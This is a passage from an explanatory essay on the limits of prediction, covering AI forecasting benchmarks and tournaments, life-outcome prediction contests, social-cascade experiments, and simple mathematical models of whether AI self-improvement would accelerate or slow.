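Like any track record, these scores show only that the floor on forecasting error is no higher than the best score so far. AI systems that have matched superforecasters could be close to that limit or far from it. Overtaking superforecasters wouldn't rule out a limit either, because the floor could be just below the new score.

A long plateau would be better evidence of a ceiling, especially if very different methods all stopped at the same score. The data from the last two Metaculus seasons are too noisy to show whether a plateau has begun, though they may look like the start of one. The 95% interval for the spring result ran from −4.87 to 2.37. With that much noise, a tournament would need about 2,600 questions, instead of 99, to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap. The summer result was noisier still, and its p-value implies a margin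 of about six points either way.

Current AI forecasters also seem to have room to improve. Telling the Future, a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, notes that they can't open some web pages that people can read, and that they sometimes miss connections or make mistakes with probability. Being able to open those pages would give them more information, and fixing the reasoning errors would help them use it better.

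A more direct sign comes from *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the news from January to March 2026 to AI systems one day at a time. The systems answered 330 open-ended questions, coming up with the possible answers themselves, and could revise their forecasts daily. GPT-5.5 did best, with its top answer right 24.8% of the time. But it got 31.2% right when asked each question separately, the day before the answer was due. It had access to the same news archive both times, so at least part of the shortfall came from poor updating. The systems also tended to stick to their earlier forecasts. When they all started from the weakest system's predictions, none recovered enough to beat making no prediction at all.

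### Returns to more thinking

Developers let users choose how much some models reason before answering. Goel and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at all five settings. Accuracy rose up to the second-highest setting, "high", but did not improve further at the highest. The model also used its tools much more at "high" than at lower settings, so the gain may reflect more searching as well as more reasoning.

Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning they did, and the bot that reasoned more scored higher in every pair. If the amount of reasoning made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 256, although the pairs weren't fully independent because they answered the same questions. With more reasoning, GPT-5.1's score relative to the other Metaculus bots rose from 4.6 to 11.3 points, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 6.2 to 8.9, and GPT-5.2's from 6.5 to 8.6. On a yes-or-no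 question, GPT-5.1's gain equals assigning about 7% more probability to what happened.

So more reasoning helps, up to a point. But developers choose what the settings mean, and one company's "high" may use far more compute than another's. To find out whether accuracy keeps rising with the logarithm of compute or levels off, researchers would have to plot it against the computation each forecast used. Even then, a plateau could reflect the limits of that model, and a better one could still get more out of the same information.

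### Searching, and knowing what to search for

More searching can also improve forecasts. In FutureSim, GPT-5.5 was twice as accurate when it could run unlimited searches as when it was given the results of a single search. With repeated searches, the model can use early results to choose later queries and find evidence that one query would miss.

More searching doesn't always help. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that restricts it. The AI system first picks a simple statistical model for the question, such as a formula for how far a share price tends to move in a week. It looks up only the numbers the formula needs and calculates a starting probability. It then adjusts the odds for relevant news that the formula leaves out. For example, a starting chance of 40% means odds of 0.67. If one piece of news multiplies the odds by 1.5 and another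 by 0.8, they become 0.8, or a chance of 44%.

In a test on 37 events, choosing the formula first took an average of 11.7 searches, compared with 23.9 for searching freely and choosing the formula afterwards. It also gave more accurate starting probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.080 against 0.088 (lower is better). On 142 questions, the structured method beat three "deep research" systems, which browse dozens of pages, and cost less per question.

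Cao and colleagues also compared a large and a small version of the same model on questions from two prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi. The table gives their Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, ordinary search | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary search | 0.134 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, structured method | 0.127 | 0.107 |
| GPT-5.4, structured method | 0.123 | 0.087 |
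| Market price | 0.149 | 0.106 |

On Polymarket, the better method improved the score by 0.012, while the larger model improved it by less than 0.005. On Kalshi, each improved it by about 0.02. How much a larger model helps therefore depends on the questions, and two model sizes are too few to draw a curve.

A better method can also reduce the need for reasoning. On 90 Polymarket questions, the ordinary search system did much worse at the lowest reasoning setting, while the structured system's performance stayed fairly stable. The relationship between accuracy and reasoning therefore depends on the method, as the weather and protein records also showed.

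### Averaging many forecasts

Forecasters can also spend compute on producing many forecasts and averaging them. Suppose each forecast has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average of n forecasts is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Only the second part shrinks as n grows. If ρ is 0.6, for example, averaging four forecasts reduces the variance to 70% of its original value, averaging ten reduces it to 64%, and averaging a million would only reduce it to about 60%. The remaining error comes from what the forecasters have in common, such as having read the same misleading news report. Adding a forecaster who makes different mistakes can reduce this error, but not irreducible error.

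The spring Metaculus results roughly fit this pattern. The best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pros, and teams of the top two to ten bots scored about −2, with no clear differences between team sizes. Teams of more than ten did worse because each added bot ranked lower than those already on the team. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The formula doesn't predict that decline because it assumes all the forecasters are equally good.

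Many of the bots probably made similar mistakes. In a survey after the spring tournament, the ten highest-placed bot makers who replied all used recent versions of GPT-5. Letting AI forecasters see one another's answers can make their forecasts even more alike. When Goel and colleagues showed three copies of the same model the group's combined forecast, the copies' forecasts converged, even though the team had told them they would be rewarded for usefully differing from the group.

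### What newer information is worth

New information can improve forecasts even when nobody gets better at forecasting. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared two market prices for each of 3,175 resolved ForecastBench questions, one from the day forecasts were due and one from ten days earlier. The older price had a Brier score of 0.084 and the newer one 0.077, so ten more days of news and trading cut the error by about 9%.

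The effect was larger in FutureSim, where the simulation lasted three months. GPT-5.5's final accuracy was 24.8% when it received new articles daily and 17.9% when it received none after the first day. A system with more compute could have searched the old articles more thoroughly, but it wouldn't have found reports of events that hadn't happened yet.

These figures don't show whether better forecasters keep their advantage at longer lead times, which would be the most direct test of Barak and Edelman's argument. ForecastBench could provide some of the data, since it collects forecasts for up to eight future dates on each data-series question.

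### Forecasters against the market price

ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and some models copy it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. A good score on these questions may therefore be weak evidence of a model's own ability.

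Dominus tested whether forecasters improve on the market price. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because a few of 527 forecasters would appear to beat the market by luck.

The scores compare each forecast with the price on the due date, which includes ten more days of news than the price the entrants saw. This makes the test stricter than in Dominus's description, where the entrants lost to the price they saw. About three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying that earlier price.

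Even so, most of these forecasters started with a good estimate, the market price, and made it worse. ForecastBench's own simple models show how much the price helped. Without it, their typical score was equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.235, close to the 0.25 for always answering 50%. With it, their typical score was about 0.10, but copying the price unchanged would have scored about 0.085. The price reflects research as well as new facts, so the models benefited from other people's thinking.

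Forecasters can beat the market price, however. On 57 questions, the superforecasters' median had a Brier score of 0.083, against 0.100 for the due-date price, a significant difference as a single test (p = 0.017). Cassi's system also beat the price (p = 0.004). Dominus argues that neither result needs correcting for multiple comparisons, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark. But Cassi's system drew attention because it was near the top of the same leaderboard, so it may have been singled out partly by luck.

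Cao and colleagues' results look better for AI, since GPT-5.4 with the structured method beat the price on both markets. Much of the Polymarket set consisted of questions about whether a share price would end up within a certain range, and even the simple formula beat the market on these. The formula often took its estimate of volatility from the options market, where traders bet on future share prices, so part of the gain came from using one market to correct another. That makes money for a trader, but it doesn't show that AI can predict events that had seemed unpredictable.

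Sports questions left much less room for improvement. On Polymarket's sports questions, the market and GPT-5.4 with ordinary search both scored 0.254 and the structured method scored 0.252, all slightly worse than answering 50% every time. On Kalshi's, the structured method scored 0.212 and the market 0.226, so sports forecasts can sometimes beat chance. Markets may also list more of the close contests, since people have little reason to bet on a contest whose result seems certain.

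### What AI traders' profits show

Some AI forecasters have made money from mispricing in prediction markets. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

The second result, in which the money grew about 55,000-fold, need not reflect extraordinary foresight. By the earlier calculation, a bettor who wins 55% of even-odds bets and stakes 10% of their capital each time would typically need about 2,200 bets to achieve that growth, or about ten a day. A lucky bettor who took much bigger risks could do it in fewer. Kalshi has many traders, and news reports tend to focus on the few with extreme results. To judge skill, we would need the full record of every AI trader, including those who lost money.

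Profits are also a poor measure of how predictable the world is. Suppose a market gives every event in some group a 50% chance, while a new AI system can identify which half have a 70% chance and which half have a 30% chance. The market's expected Brier score is 0.25 and the system's is 0.21. The system buys contracts on the likelier events and sells those on the others until their prices reach 70% and 30%, which brings the market's score to 0.21 as well. The system can't make any more money, although everyone who looks at the prices now has a better forecast.

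If AI keeps improving, AI forecasters could therefore stay level with the market every year while both become more accurate. A market that nobody can beat might still be far from the limit of predictability if nobody has found the relevant information or the right way to analyse it. The gap between forecasters and the market price measures what the market has missed so far.

The accuracy of the price itself is more informative if the questions and lead times stay comparable, but that is hard to arrange. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published score on ForecastBench's market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 (higher is better), even though their forecasts hadn't changed since 2024. According to Dominus, the mix of resolved questions had become harder, which changed the scale.

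### Conditional and long-range questions

Most tournament questions are about what will happen, but a planner needs to know what will happen if they take a particular action. AI forecasters have been tested much less on these conditional questions. The blog Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had run such a test about a year earlier, and that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expected gradual improvement, thought AI was still behind top superforecasters, and were preparing a new test.

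Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. If a bad economy makes voters choose the opposition, the economy may well be bad after the opposition wins, but that doesn't mean the victory caused it. A forecaster would have to separate the effect of the vote from the conditions that led to it. Nobody can observe what would have happened under the other government, so a forecast of that effect can't be scored against an actual outcome.

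The institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see the full range of outcomes and the effect of that decision. They can compare how well AI systems handle ordinary, conditional and causal questions. The game is simpler than the real world, but the differences between the three kinds of question may be similar in both.

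Long-range forecasts are hard to test because researchers have to wait for the results. Forecasts in the Metaculus Cup extend only about four months ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge on questions that take years to resolve, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this. Astral Codex Ten mentions one study of 25-year forecasts, but it included only human forecasters.

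Forecasts about AI have been poor even over short periods. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year, and AI solved one in that time. They had also underestimated AI progress in earlier years. These errors may all come from one mistake, since progress in different areas of AI tends to go together. Or the usual method of starting from past frequencies and adjusting slightly may fail when a field changes quickly. If so, the errors come more from the method than from any limit on what anyone could have predicted.

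Researchers could test long-range forecasting without waiting decades by training an AI system only on text from before a certain date, then asking it about the years that followed. But they would have to keep all information about later events out of the training data, and there is much less text from older periods. All the questions would also be about the same history, so a single surprise, such as a world war, could determine the answers to many of them.

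## Predicting lives and popularity from large data sets

In a forecasting tournament, a system with more compute can also run more searches, so a better score may come from new facts as well as from better reasoning. Social scientists have separated the two by giving many teams the same data and letting them use any method. If very different methods reach about the same accuracy, better modelling of those data would probably improve predictions only a little.

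The best-known contest of this kind is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used a long-running survey of families who had a child in a large US city around 2000. The 160 teams received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. For half the families, they also received six outcomes from age 15: the child's grade point average (GPA), the child's grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship, eviction, a layoff of the main caregiver, and the caregiver's participation in job training. They had to predict these outcomes for the other families.

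The organisers scored the predictions by R², the share of the squared error that a model removes compared with predicting the average for everyone. A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. For yes-or-no outcomes, R² is the same as the forecasters' skill score with the overall frequency as the baseline.

According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for GPA and about 0.05 for grit. An R² of 0.19 for GPA means the typical error fell from 0.65 of a grade point to 0.59. The table gives results from *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* for the yes-or-no outcomes.

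| Outcome | Share of families | R² with four variables | Best R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff | 21% | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| Job training | 23% | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Eviction | 6% | 0.014 | 0.044 |

An expert chose the variables for the four-variable model, which used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus the same outcome, or a close proxy, measured at age nine. The model beat many of the 160 submissions.

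A low R² doesn't make a prediction useless, especially for rare events. Suppose a model identifies a tenth of families with a 20% chance of eviction, while the rest have a 4.4% chance. The first group's risk is more than four times as high, but the model's R² is only 0.04. The IMV paper converts gains in accuracy into expected winnings from bets. On that scale, the best layoff model's advantage over the four-variable model was 0.010, the same as the casino's edge in blackjack. An organisation that makes thousands of similar decisions could benefit from an edge that small, as a casino does.

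The teams used a wide range of methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. Their errors varied mostly by family, and combining the submissions hardly helped. This is good evidence that no method in common use at the time would have done much better. It is weaker evidence about the irreducible error, because all the teams learned from the same 2,121 families and could have missed the same patterns.

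### Interviews with the families

To find out where the errors came from, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose GPA was far above or below the best model's prediction. They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

(variance of the outcome among people with identical data) + (average squared gap between the prediction and those people's true average)

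This is the split of the Brier score from the first section, applied to any outcome. The first part is the irreducible error, and Lundberg and colleagues call the second part learning error.

Some of the irreducible error came from events after age nine. One girl, Bella, had a happy childhood, but then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed and Bella began to struggle at school. The model predicted a GPA of 3.15 for a boy called Charles, who got 1.75. He attended an online school and that term did his schoolwork in the basement, where he often played video games. After his mother stopped this, his grades recovered.

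In other cases, the survey missed something that already existed. Lola got 3.75 against a prediction of 3.04, with the help of a neighbour who got her ready for school and grandparents who gave her a home. Hennessey told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options, which didn't capture the physical fights or the nights when her mother threw her out. The model predicted 2.71 and she got 1.25.

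Of the three causes of error described earlier, missing facts clearly explain the errors about Lola and Hennessey, and a better survey could have supplied those facts. For Bella and Charles, the crucial facts didn't exist yet at the time of the survey. An interview can't show whether such events were undetermined or whether someone with much better information could have predicted them. Either way, more computation on the same survey answers would not have revealed them.

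Much of the learning error comes from having too few examples rather than too little computing power. Even with only two values each, 12,942 variables would allow 2^12,942 combinations. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and the model included only their separate effects and their effects in pairs, it would still have to estimate 500,500 numbers from data on about 2,000 children. Adding families reduces learning error but leaves the irreducible error unchanged. The irreducible error falls when variables are added, but learning error can then rise because the model has more patterns to learn from the same number of families.

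The interviews can't show how large each part is. People can also usually find a reason for an outcome they already know, although the team reduced this risk by hiding the predicted and actual GPA from the main interviewer. The interviews did not produce a short list of extra questions that would have made the predictions much better.

### Millions of models for the same families

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) applied far more computation to data from the same survey. They trained up to 15,160 models to predict each of 484 outcomes at age 15, which took 959 hours of computing. Most outcomes were hard to predict, though some were much easier than others. Even for the easiest, the winning model was typically little better than a very simple procedure. On the Challenge's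 outcomes, this automated search did about as well as the best of the human teams.

That is strong evidence of diminishing returns to trying more models of the usual kinds. But Cantrell and colleagues chose methods from standard software libraries, and each model used at most 50 variables. A language model could have an advantage over these methods because it has already learned a lot about people's lives from other text, and that knowledge could make up for a shortage of examples.

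*LifeSentence* (2026) applies this idea by describing each event in a person's life in ordinary language and using the descriptions to tune an existing language model to predict life events. The paper notes that training a similar network from scratch takes a large data set, which few surveys can supply. Better modelling might therefore predict more from a small survey than the older methods did. To show that, a language model would have to beat simple models as well as other neural networks, and in the Challenge even a four-variable model was hard to beat.

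### Predicting births from surveys and registers

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a contest in the Netherlands that compared a language model with older methods. In the contest, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. All the teams could use a survey, and a smaller group also used government registers covering the whole population.

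The contest scored models by F1, a combined measure that is high only if the model identified most of the people who had a child and most of the people it identified did have one. A perfect score is 1.

| Data | People in the training set | Simple demographic model | Best model | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 987 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.86–0.94 |
| Registers | About 4 million | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.88–0.96 |

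Both winners used decision trees, a well-established method. Two newer approaches to the register data, a transformer trained on sequences of life events and a fine-tuned large language model, each scored 0.57. This comparison is the most direct test of modern AI on fixed data about people's lives, and the AI models did no better than the older method. However, it included only one language model, and a stronger one might do better.

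The survey's advantage is smaller than it looks, because 22% of the people in the survey had a child, compared with 15% in the registers, and a high F1 is easier to reach when the event is more common. With the shares equalised, the survey model's F1 was 0.63. But it also had a lower squared error than the register model when both made predictions for the same people. Survey answers from about a thousand people therefore predicted who would have a child at least as well as the official records of 4 million.

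The main reason is that the survey asked people whether and when they intended to have children. A model using only that answer scored 0.64, and just 38% of the survey submissions beat it. When Sivak and colleagues retrained two of the top models without the answer, their accuracy dropped substantially, so the other variables couldn't replace it.

Adding more people helped much less. A register model trained on a sample as small as the survey's scored 0.50, so having about 4,000 times as many people added 0.09, nearly all of it from the first 100,000 people. In an interview with Maffeo and Rudin, the sociologist Matthew Salganik, who led the Fragile Families Challenge, doubted that another 13,000 variables would make a big difference, but said of having a million times more families, "who knows?" For predicting births, at least, adding people had almost stopped helping well before that point.

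### How much of a birth is luck

To estimate the ceiling, Sivak and colleagues simulated people whose births depended only on their age, whether they had a partner, their intentions and chance. Chance determined how many months conception took, whether the pregnancy succeeded and whether contraception failed. The range in the table comes from assuming that contraceptive failure accounts for 1% to 17% of births.

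This is not a strict limit. The simulation treats differences in fertility between people of the same age as luck, although medical tests could reveal some of them. It also leaves out other kinds of chance, such as an unexpected break-up, and including them would lower the limit.

Xu and colleagues argue that a large gap between the ceiling and the best current accuracy makes better algorithms worth pursuing. The gap is large in the Dutch results, but very different methods reached similar scores, and the five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. The registers probably lack the information needed to identify those people, in which case a better algorithm would not close much of the gap.

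### What richer records can add

Results from other data sets also depend heavily on what the records contain. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (2026) tried to predict individual lifespans from basic social and demographic facts. The best combination of machine-learning methods reached an R² of 0.013, and most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82 years.

Denmark's registers contain far more. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) describes life2vec, a transformer trained on day-by-day records of health, education, jobs, income and addresses in a country of six million people. LifeSentence's developers note that these sequences help to predict who will die. But the Dutch contest included a version of life2vec, so detailed histories and a modern network aren't enough to predict every outcome.

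Language models can also use material that earlier methods could hardly analyse. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used thousands of decades-old essays by people born in Britain in 1958. Predictions from the essays were close to, or better than, those from genetic data or expert assessments.

The contest results put a rough bound on what more compute can add when the data are a fixed table of survey answers, but not on what better data can add. A more capable system may be able to use recordings, letters or medical notes that nobody had put into the table. It could also suggest better questions for the next survey.

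### Hits that change when history reruns

Researchers can rerun a small market, unlike a child's life. In 2006 Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published Music Lab, an experiment in which more than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. In one group, visitors saw nothing about other people's choices. In the other eight, they saw how often earlier visitors in their own group had downloaded each song.

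All eight groups started with the same songs and no downloads, but they produced different hits. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, while the rest could finish almost anywhere in the rankings. One song, "Lockdown", came first in one group and 40th in another. Success in these groups was more unequal and less predictable than when visitors chose independently.

As in the twin experiments with weather models, small early differences grew. A forecaster who knew exactly how appealing each song was, but not which visitors would arrive first, could not have predicted which group would make "Lockdown" a hit. For anyone with only that information, the differences between groups are irreducible error.

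In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) looked for a similar limit on Twitter. They predicted how often people would retweet each of 852 million tweets containing links, using only information from before it was posted. The best model had an R² of 0.42, or 0.48 for the 183 million tweets with complete data. A user's past success predicted retweets almost as well by itself as all the variables together. Information about the content had an R² below 0.05, but the measures were crude, such as the website and a topic guessed from the headline. Current language models could read the linked article, so this part of the result may not hold for them.

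The team then simulated 8 billion cascades, in which a post spreads from user to user, on a network of 7 million users. They could measure luck directly by starting the same post from the same user 1,000 times. If every post was equally contagious, a forecaster with perfect knowledge could reach an R² of 0.93. If contagiousness varied by 15% around a low average, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60. Martin and colleagues think this is because more contagious posts have larger cascades, whose sizes vary more. Errors in estimating contagiousness also lowered the R² a forecaster could reach. In one setting, increasing the error from 20% to 30% cut R² from 0.8 to below 0.6.

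Martin and colleagues conclude that realistic limits are not far above the accuracy they achieved. That is plausible but far from certain, because the limits depend heavily on how much real posts vary in contagiousness, which they could only assume. R² also depends heavily on a few enormous cascades, so a forecaster could rank ordinary tweets much better without raising R² much.

Forecasts improve considerably once the first results are in. Early retweets help predict a tweet's final total, and a film's opening weekend helps predict its total sales. No amount of compute can supply these figures in advance, but a publisher can release many items, wait to see which ones become popular, and promote those. A film studio can't do this as easily, because it must spend most of the money before anyone buys a ticket.

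## Mathematical models of self-improvement under limited prediction

The slowdown claim depends on how each improvement in an AI system affects the speed of the next one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put this into an equation:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom gives no units for either, so the equation can't produce a forecast until somebody specifies how both change as intelligence grows.

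Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, works out two cases. Write I for intelligence and let the effort be αI + β, where αI is the system's own contribution and β comes from outside, for example from a human team. If recalcitrance is a constant k, then

dI/dt = (αI + β)/k

Once the system does most of the work, it grows in proportion to its own intelligence, so growth is exponential. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, as cI, then

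dI/dt = (αI + β)/(cI)

For large I this rate approaches α/c, a fixed amount per year, so growth is linear. Suppose the system does all the work and at first gains 10% of its starting intelligence a year. After 50 years it is 148 times as intelligent as it was if recalcitrance is constant, but only six times if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. Benthall thinks a rise is plausible because a system would probably find the easiest improvements first.

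### Four ways to predict better

Part of becoming more intelligent in any field, including AI design, is predicting better in that field. Benthall therefore argues that if prediction is highly recalcitrant, meaning very hard to improve, no system can set off an intelligence explosion by itself.

The predictor in this argument follows Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D:

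P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(D|H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(D) is the overall probability of the data. Such a predictor can improve in four ways.

| What could improve | Limit | Recalcitrance, according to Benthall |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | A perfect calculation | Infinite at the limit |
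| Speed of the calculation | The hardware | Infinite at the limit |
| Prior | The true prior | Infinite, because the system can't improve it intelligently |
| Data | None | Unknown, because it depends on the environment |

The first two limits are real, but Benthall doesn't show that any system is close to them. Exact Bayesian calculation is often infeasible. With 100 unknown yes-or-no facts that all affect one another, it can mean adding up 2¹⁰⁰ cases, so practical systems have to approximate. There has also been ample room to speed up calculation. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an OpenAI finding that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

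A distant ceiling hardly slows growth until the system gets near it. Suppose intelligence grows almost exponentially at first, then slows smoothly as it approaches a ceiling of 1,000 times its starting level. It reaches 500 times its starting level after 6.9 units of time, compared with 6.2 without the ceiling.

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence makes an argument that resembles Barak and Edelman's. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a paper first written in 2016, gives him much the same answer, that a limit on prediction doesn't imply either that humans are near it or that a machine would take long to pass them.

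The claim about priors is the weakest. Benthall defines the prior as whatever the system believes before it sees any data, so by definition the system has no evidence for improving it. But a predictor can learn a good prior for a new problem from earlier ones. Suppose a factory makes two kinds of coin in equal numbers, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. After seeing a new coin land heads once, someone who has tested many of these coins will put the chance of heads on the next toss at 82%, while someone who started out thinking every bias equally likely will put it at 67%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.148 and 0.171 (lower is better). Benthall could fairly reply that the earlier coins count as data, but then the limit on priors adds nothing to the argument, which depends entirely on how hard it is to get data.

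Benthall admits this and calls the argument less than decisive. Better data and faster hardware would both improve predictions, and how hard they are to obtain depends on the system's surroundings. AI research is a favourable case, since most of its data come from computer experiments, which an AI system can run itself. A company whose AI system earns money can also buy more hardware for it. Data or hardware could still become steadily harder to obtain, which would make recalcitrance rise with intelligence, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine how fast.

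### Felten's argument from chess

The computer scientist Edward Felten reached a similar conclusion without appealing to prediction, in the CITP blog post mentioned in the first section. Felten starts from the steady rise in chess programs' Elo ratings as compute grew exponentially, and asks what would follow if designing machines were like playing chess, so that exponential growth in a machine's intelligence brought only linear growth in its skill at designing other machines. The rate of improvement would then be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence:

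dI/dt ∝ log I

This gives the T log T growth described earlier, in which the system improves at an almost constant speed.

Felten says nobody can know whether machine design is like this, but finds it very plausible. He uses the example mainly to dispute the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

It does refute "unquestionably", but the result depends heavily on the choice of scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that chess programs have improved exponentially if measured by their odds of winning, since Elo is a log-odds scale. Felten's equation assumes that research speed follows the Elo-like measure of design skill, and chess results can't show whether it does. A machine with twice the odds of beating a rival designer might do twice as much research.

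### Growth below, at and above the threshold

Bostrom's equation and Felten's are both cases of a rate that depends on the current level. A convenient family to compare is

dI/dt = I^φ

where φ measures how strongly intelligence speeds up its own growth. If the system does all the work, constant recalcitrance means φ = 1, and recalcitrance proportional to intelligence means φ = 0. Recalcitrance that falls as intelligence rises gives a φ above 1.

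Every system in the table starts at I = 1, and one unit of time is how long the first doubling would take at the initial speed. Felten's rule would give a rate of zero at I = 1, so the table uses 1 + ln I instead.

| Time | Felten's rule | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 10 | 35 | 36 | 22,000 | – |
| 100 | 620 | 2,600 | 3 × 10⁴³ | – |

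With φ = 0.5, intelligence keeps growing but each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. With φ = 1, every doubling takes the same time. With φ = 1.5, each doubling takes 29% less time than the last, and the equation gives infinite intelligence at time 2. This means that growth accelerates until something outside the equation stops it, not that intelligence would literally become infinite.

The chess record shows how much Felten's choice of scale matters. The odds of winning grew roughly as compute to the power 0.6. If research speed followed the odds, φ would be 0.6 and intelligence at time 100 would be about 10,800, compared with 620 under Felten's rule. Growth would still be slower than exponential.

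The growth regime also does not determine how many years growth takes. Felten notes that a savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially without making anyone suddenly rich. *Why AI may not foom*, a 2012 forum post, describes a hypothetical AI system that, after 80 years of human AI research, starts out as productive as all the world's AI researchers. If it adds one year's worth of such progress each year, its software improves by 1.25% in the first year, and at that rate a doubling takes more than 50 years.

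### How long one round takes

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but in practice somebody has to design, train and test each new system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the time for one round of this the generation time, and shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If each round takes some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, so growth can be faster than exponential but can't become infinite within that period.

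Ord takes an example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI systems working as researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster computers, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If a doubling can never take less than a month, the first five take almost four years and every later one takes a month. Growth is then exponential, but speed still rises about 4,000-fold a year.

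Unpredictability could impose a minimum generation time. If researchers can't predict what a system will do once trained, they have to train it and see, which takes time. Ord doesn't estimate how short the generations could become.

### The economists' condition

Economists start from a similar equation for technological progress:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI software, measured by how much research the AI systems can do on a given amount of hardware, and R is the research effort. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed, R is proportional to A. Then

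φ = 1 + λ − β

This is above 1 exactly when r = λ/β is above 1. Here r is the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles.

Forethought illustrates the threshold with an example in which AI researchers each write one paper a month. Once they have written enough papers to double the software's efficiency, the same hardware can run twice as many researchers. The table shows how long each doubling takes in two cases.

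| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed if each takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the first, r is 0.63 and progress dwindles. In the second, r is 1.7 and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. *Why AI may not foom* had already stated in 2012 that growth is steady if each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, and accelerates if it takes less.

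Researchers can estimate r by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. Forethought reports these central estimates from the research group Epoch AI: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for the SAT solvers described earlier. Computer chess, Felten's example, has the lowest return of the five and is the only one below the threshold. The estimate for image recognition, probably the most relevant to modern AI, ranges from 0.8 to 2.4.

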